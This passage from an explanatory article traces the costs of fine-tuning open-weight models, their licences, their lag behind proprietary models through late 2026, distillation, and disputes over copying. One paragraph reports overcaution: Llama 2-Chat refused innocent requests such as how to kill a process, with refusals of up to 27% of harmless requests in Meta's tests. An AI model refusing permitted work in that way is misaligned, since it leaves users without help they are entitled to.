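| Pretraining Llama 3.1 405B | $46 million to $170 million | Meta |
| Answers for Alpaca | Under $500 | The Stanford team, at OpenAI's listed price |
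| Conversations for Vicuna | Nothing for LMSYS | OpenAI and ShareGPT's users |
| Fine-tuning Alpaca and Vicuna 13B | Under $100 and about $300 | The two teams |
| Running a small Llama model | From $0.10 per million tokens | Whoever uses it |

It's arguably unfair to charge Meta's pretraining to Alpaca, since Meta would have trained LLaMA anyway and thousands of other projects used the same weights. Touvron and colleagues similarly argue in the Llama 2 paper that because Meta released the models, other companies don't have to repeat the pretraining. Spread over a thousand fine-tuned models, Llama 2 70B's $3 million pretraining cost comes to $3,000 each.

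That is a good argument for sharing weights, but it doesn't make the base model free. Fine-tuners who want a stronger base model have to wait for someone to spend millions of dollars on one and give it away. Sernau's claim that open models cost almost nothing to improve was true of small changes, but the largest improvements came with new base models, which Meta paid for.

### Abilities lost in tuning

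Fine-tuning also has costs that don't appear on a bill. Training adjusts the same weights that hold a model's earlier abilities, so a model can get better at one thing and worse at another. Researchers call this forgetting. The experiments on Llama models described earlier include several clear cases, with scores in per cent:

| Model and training | What got worse | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
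| LLaMA 13B, tuned on Self-Instruct data | Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 42.3 | 30.4 |
| LLaMA 13B, tuned on step-by-step solutions | Code (HumanEval, ten attempts) | 28.6 | 23.7 |
| Tülu 2 70B, trained with DPO | Questions in 11 languages (TyDi QA) | 53.6 | 35.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, turned into a 49B reasoning model | Exact instructions (IFEval) | 92.1 | 81.9 |

The models lost between 11% and 33% of their earlier scores. Three of the four runs still achieved their purpose. The exception was the Self-Instruct run, which produced many wrong answers.

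A model may keep an ability but score lower because it answers in a form that the test doesn't accept. Later training restored most of what the reasoning model had lost. Nvidia had also removed parts of that model before tuning it, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole drop. Whatever the cause, a team that tunes a model for mathematics and tests it only on mathematics won't notice that it has become worse at code.

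Developers can limit the damage by using LoRA, by mixing in examples of the older skills, or by penalising the model for drifting from its earlier predictions. Each method has a drawback. For example, a model trained with LoRA learns less from large amounts of new material, and the extra examples take more computing. Developers also have to test the abilities they weren't trying to change.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, even when the new data contain nothing harmful.

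Safety training can make a model less useful. Soon after Llama 2-Chat came out, users complained that it refused innocent requests, such as how to make spicy mayonnaise or how to kill a process (stop a running program). Lambert notes that in Meta's own tests, the model refused up to 27% of requests that sounded risky but were harmless. A popular explanation was that Meta had applied RLHF for so long that the chat model learned the reward models' mistakes. Anyone who fine-tuned the chat version inherited this problem, while anyone who used the base model had to add safety training themselves.

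### What the licences allowed

Taori and colleagues built Alpaca for $600 in March 2023 but banned its commercial use for three reasons. Meta had licensed LLaMA for noncommercial use only. The training answers came from text-davinci-003, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop models that compete with OpenAI. The team also hadn't built adequate safety measures. It published its data and training recipe immediately but asked Meta for guidance before releasing the weights.

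A fine-tuned model could be subject to two sets of restrictions, one from the base model and one from the training data. Vicuna was subject to both, and LMSYS added a third, ShareGPT's privacy practices. OpenAI's terms are a contract with its customers, and it is less clear how they apply to someone who downloads conversations that other people posted, but LMSYS treated them as binding on its demo. Guanaco was subject only to the base model's restrictions, because volunteers wrote its training answers.

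Because of the ban on competing models, a company that wanted to sell its chatbot needed training answers from a more expensive source, such as the employees who wrote them for Databricks.

Meta removed the first obstacle in July 2023, when it released Llama 2 for both research and commercial use. The new licence made an exception for large rivals, requiring any company with more than 700 million monthly active users at the time of release to get separate permission from Meta. Lambert called this clause "petty". He also withdrew the term "open source" from his first article about the model, because neither its development nor its use was fully open to everyone.

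Llama 2's licence included a ban similar to OpenAI's. Users could not use the model's output to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives. A team could sell a fine-tuned Llama 2, but it couldn't use Llama 2's output to train another company's base model.

Meta dropped that ban in July 2024 with the Llama 3.1 Community License, which lets developers use the model's output to train other models. If they distribute the result, they have to begin its name with "Llama" and display the words "Built with Llama". Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron, which is built directly on Llama weights, has a name that meets this requirement. Meta kept the 700-million-user threshold.

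This change made it much cheaper to imitate a strong model legally. Llama 3.1 405B was about as good as GPT-4, and hosting companies offered it for $3.50 per million tokens, less than a fifth of what GPT-3's output had cost in 2022. Developers could now train on a strong model's answers and keep the right to sell the resulting model. The Tülu 3 team still took some of its training answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet later in 2024.

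By 2025, developers who disliked Meta's conditions had many alternatives. Stanford HAI's 2026 report counts 95 notable models released in 2025. The most common form of release was API access, with 45 models, followed by open weights with no restrictions on use.

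## How far can open-weight models catch up?

The leading open-weight models of late 2026 are built on their developers' own base models, not on Llama. The strongest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a three-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot made by post-training its own Kimi K3, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Moonshot's main Chinese rivals, Z.ai and DeepSeek, also pretrain their own models. Researchers used to experiment on Llama by default, but Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, says they now use Qwen.

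The cheap fine-tuning methods of 2023 don't scale to models this large. Even at four bits per weight, three trillion parameters need 1,500 GB, about 30 times the memory of the GPU used to fine-tune the largest Guanaco. Catching up now depends mostly on companies that can afford pretraining and choose to release the weights for free.

### The lag in late 2026

Researchers usually measure the gap as a lag, meaning how far back they have to go to find a proprietary model about as good as the best open one. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each day in the period, it found the last date on which the best proprietary model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model, then averaged the lags.

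The four-month lag depends on what "clearly better" means. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamplings of the benchmark scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (April 2026), for example, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), but the margins of error on all three scores overlap.

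In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a simpler method and a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He measured how far each open model lagged behind the first public proprietary model to reach its score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models are six to seven months behind proprietary models in cybersecurity, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that score between those of GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), and warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

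That estimate counts up to October, but GLM-5.3 came out on 18 August (Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*), when it was about four to five and a half months behind. This agrees fairly well with tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched proprietary models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On simulated attacks with many steps, it matched one from almost seven months earlier. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran fewer of the long tests, so it treats them as weaker evidence.

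### Public and private tests

Open-weight models tend to do worse, relative to proprietary ones, on benchmarks whose questions are secret. Epoch AI therefore thinks its estimate of their lag may be too short. Public questions can end up in the training data, and even a developer who avoids them can build practice tasks that closely resemble them, which Cloutier and colleagues say is easy.

All developers can train on tasks that resemble a benchmark's, but open-weight developers may have more reason to. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says that Chinese open-weight companies focus slightly more on benchmark scores because keeping up with the frontier is crucial to attracting money and users. For example, if the best proprietary score rises by two points a month and this training adds four points to an open model's score, the open model's lag appears two months shorter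 than it is. A private test removes most of that advantage.

Private tests can also underestimate open models. To keep the questions secret, a tester may run the model somewhere other than the developer's service, perhaps with worse settings. AISI did not use the developers' services, and it thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models.

Open models also struggle with unfamiliar work. They trailed proprietary models by about seven months on a furniture assembly test that Epoch AI built from 60 photos, according to its *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that the proprietary models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while the open ones had trouble even with those.

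### Months and points

The gap in points can change a lot while the lag in months hardly moves. If F(t) is the best proprietary score on day t and L is the lag, the gap in points is

G = F(t) − F(t − L)

so it depends on how much the proprietary models improved during the lag. In Raschka's figures the best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, Kimi K3.1 Pro 337 and Ergo 323. Kimi's lag was 47% shorter than Ergo's, but its gap of 31 points was only 31% smaller than Ergo's 45. The proprietary frontier had gained about 31 points in the last 93 days and only about 14 in the 84 days before that.

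A single release can also widen the gap in points without immediately changing the time lag. In October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis had scored Kimi at 55 on its main index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. No open model had come so close before, though Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights. Then Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and the gap in points widened. The lag didn't jump, because Raschka was still measuring it from Fable 5.1, which Kimi had matched. When nobody releases anything, the lag grows by a day every day while the gap in points stays the same.

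For measures that grow exponentially, a lag corresponds to a ratio. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task a model can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind and that the task length for proprietary models doubles every 5.5 months. Proprietary models can therefore handle tasks

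2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74

times as long. If the doubling took only three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long.

This is why the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could find GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models, even though it was only a few months behind. Those months included the April 2026 release of two proprietary models that made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured.

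### Meta's Muse models

Meta's best models are now proprietary. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in July 2024 called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". But Meta later discussed abandoning the open release of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. The model scored 155.1 on the ECI, within three points of the best model at the time. Meta said it would "eventually" offer open versions.

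The small Muse Glimmer followed in August with downloadable weights, and Muse Spark Open in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the October model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta says it runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers with up to 512 GB of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the model would take up 816 GB of their maximum combined 1,024 GB.

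Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2 but behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Ergo took the American lead in December.

Meta already had better models when it released Muse Spark Open. It had unveiled the proprietary Muse Wonder a few days earlier, and Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is an older version of Muse Spark with extra safety training, which lowered its score on Artificial Analysis's index by about a point. So part of the lag between open and proprietary models is a business decision by companies that make both.

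The licence is stricter than Llama's in some ways. Lambert lists its main conditions:

- Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse".
- A company with revenue above $20 million a month, across its whole business, needs a separate licence to deploy the model.
- Users must accept a policy on permitted uses.
- The conditions also cover the model's output and anything derived from it.

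The revenue threshold affects far more companies than Llama's limit of 700 million monthly users did. Lambert also finds it unclear whether developers can safely train other models on the output, as Llama 3.1's licence allowed. The new licence permits internal research and applications. Lambert expects many people to ignore the conditions and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

### The case for convergence

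People who expect the gap to close point out that methods don't stay secret. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a proprietary company makes an advance, competitors work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next advance. Just knowing that something is possible helps competitors. After OpenAI released o1, several other companies built reasoning models within months. Competitors can also train on the leading model's answers.

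Open models seem to be catching up faster. Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match the first important proprietary model of each period. The time roughly halved with each period, from about 17 months for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 8.5 months for o1 and 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5.

The halving depends on which models are compared. If Llama 3 70B had already caught up with GPT-3.5 in April 2024, as its test scores suggest, the first figure falls to about 13.5 months. In the latest period, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the team's own tests, and open models took six months to pass it. The resulting series of 13.5, 8.5 and 6 months still falls, but more slowly. It also measures only how long open models take to match a particular proprietary model, while proprietary developers keep releasing newer ones. For example, GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in June 2026, the same month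 Anthropic released Fable 5.

Raschka's lags are closer to what matters here, because they compare each open model with the proprietary frontier on the day its weights came out:

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
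| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

The best of these did hardly better in 2026 than Llama 3.1 did in 2024. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses another Artificial Analysis index, is more encouraging. It reports that the lag fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026, though the trend starts at an unusually bad moment for open models, which makes progress look faster. The average lag reported by Epoch AI rose slightly, from three months, or about 7 points, in October 2025 to four months, or 8 points, by May 2026.

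In cybersecurity the evidence for convergence is better, since AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Mozilla also estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for proprietary ones. If both rates continued, the ratio of 1.74 would disappear in about 11 months:

log₂ 1.74 / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) = 0.80 / 0.075 ≈ 11

Such extrapolations have a poor record. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended the trend on Artificial Analysis's index and forecast that an open model would be at the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind.

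### The case for a lasting lag

In February 2026 Lambert predicted that open models would stay in "perpetual catch-up", most likely six to nine months behind. They keep reaching levels that recently seemed impressive, but by then the best proprietary models can do something more valuable. His range fits Ergo and the cybersecurity estimate, and only just includes Epoch AI's stricter figure. Kimi K3.1 Pro has done better than he predicted, at least on public benchmarks.

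Computing power is the most obvious reason for a lasting lag. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it couldn't meet demand. Krywko (2026) argues in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that this shortage makes releasing the weights practical, because other companies can then run the model on their own machines.

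But if computing power decides everything, a tenfold disadvantage should have produced a much longer lag. Interconnects calls it surprising that the margin hadn't grown by mid-2026. Lambert suggests that the reason may be the logarithmic relationship between computing and performance. In a simple version, a model's score is

S = a + b × log₁₀ C

where C is the computing used and a and b are constants. A company with ten times as much computing then leads by b points, whether the amounts are small or enormous. If both companies increase their computing at the same rate, the gap stays at b. On this account, more computing keeps the proprietary companies ahead without letting them pull away, which is roughly what the figures show. Epoch AI similarly found Chinese models, open and closed, between four and 14 months behind American ones since 2023, and never ahead.

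A newer argument is that proprietary developers learn more from their users. Developers now improve models largely by reinforcement learning on realistic tasks, and a company whose customers use its coding tools all day can see which tasks matter and where the model fails. A developer that publishes weights sees much less of how others use them. Interconnects predicts that this will give proprietary models their first clear technical advantage. That advantage would be hard to see in benchmark scores, but there are signs of it. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software around it.

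Funding could matter more than any of these factors. Interconnects predicted that Chinese open-weight companies would have trouble getting funding, perhaps from late 2026, and that this would affect their models three to nine months later. Companies also change their minds about releasing weights, as Meta did twice.

The published lags also leave out models that companies have trained but not released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. The best open model therefore trails the best model anywhere by more than Raschka's 93 days, though outsiders can't measure how much more.

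Together, the figures fit a lag that varies between about two and seven months better than one that steadily shrinks or one that grows. The lag matters less to someone with a fixed job to automate, because once an open model can do that job, they don't need a newer proprietary model that can do harder ones.

### When a teacher limits its student

If open models catch up partly by copying, one might expect them never to get past the models they copy. The largest controlled study of this is by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on ordinary web text. Their students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which is far more information than the bare text that Alpaca was trained on. The loss for each token is

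L = −Σ q(a) log p(a)

where q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, p(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens.

This loss is lowest when the student copies the teacher exactly, mistakes included. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.7. A student that also gives it 0.7 has a loss of 0.61. A better student that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.76, so training lowers that probability towards 0.7.

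Some student models predicted real text better than the teachers they were trained to imitate. A student never copies its teacher perfectly, and some of what it fails to copy may be the teacher's errors. But beyond a certain point, improving the teacher made the student worse, because the student could no longer imitate it well enough to benefit. Researchers call this the capacity gap. It depended on how much each model could learn, which was only partly a matter of size.

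Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the student's training budget is below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or will have other uses. With enough data and computing power, ordinary training does at least as well. Someone who copies a proprietary model automatically meets the second condition, because another company has paid for the teacher, but the advantage of copying still disappears as the training budget grows.

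These results are about predicting web text with fairly small models, so they apply only loosely to reasoning or coding. There, developers have a way past the teacher, because they can check answers. Suppose a teacher solves a certain type of problem only 20% of the time. In 16 attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution is

1 − 0.8¹⁶ = 97%

Training a student only on the correct solutions gives it the right answer to nearly all of these problems, although its teacher usually gets them wrong. Reinforcement learning takes the student further because it learns from its own successes. This helped Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra overtake its teacher, R1. A teacher therefore limits its student most when the student learns only from the teacher's answers and nobody checks them.

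Lambert makes the same point about the best open models. Copying probably explains much of their catching up, but it seems to matter less now that models learn more from experience than from a teacher.

### Complaints about copying

By 2026 proprietary companies were complaining about copying on a far larger scale than Alpaca's. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's output. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, more than 20 times the size of the dataset used to train the R1-distilled Llamas. Google has also complained about companies sending its models huge numbers of prompts to train cheaper imitations, according to *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*.

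Epoch AI's rough guess is that training on a stronger model's output, as the companies are accused of doing, can reduce the computing needed for broadly similar performance several-fold. That would narrow a tenfold disadvantage in computing without removing it. A company that copies still has to build its own training tasks and run its own reinforcement learning. Interconnects likewise argues that new rules against copying would not decide the balance between open and proprietary models.

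Proprietary companies can protect themselves by keeping their strongest models private or selling them only to chosen customers, but they lose revenue by doing so. Governments have fewer good options. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Interconnects argues that a ban on open models above a certain size couldn't work, because another country would eventually train and release one, and Americans would use it with less oversight than before.
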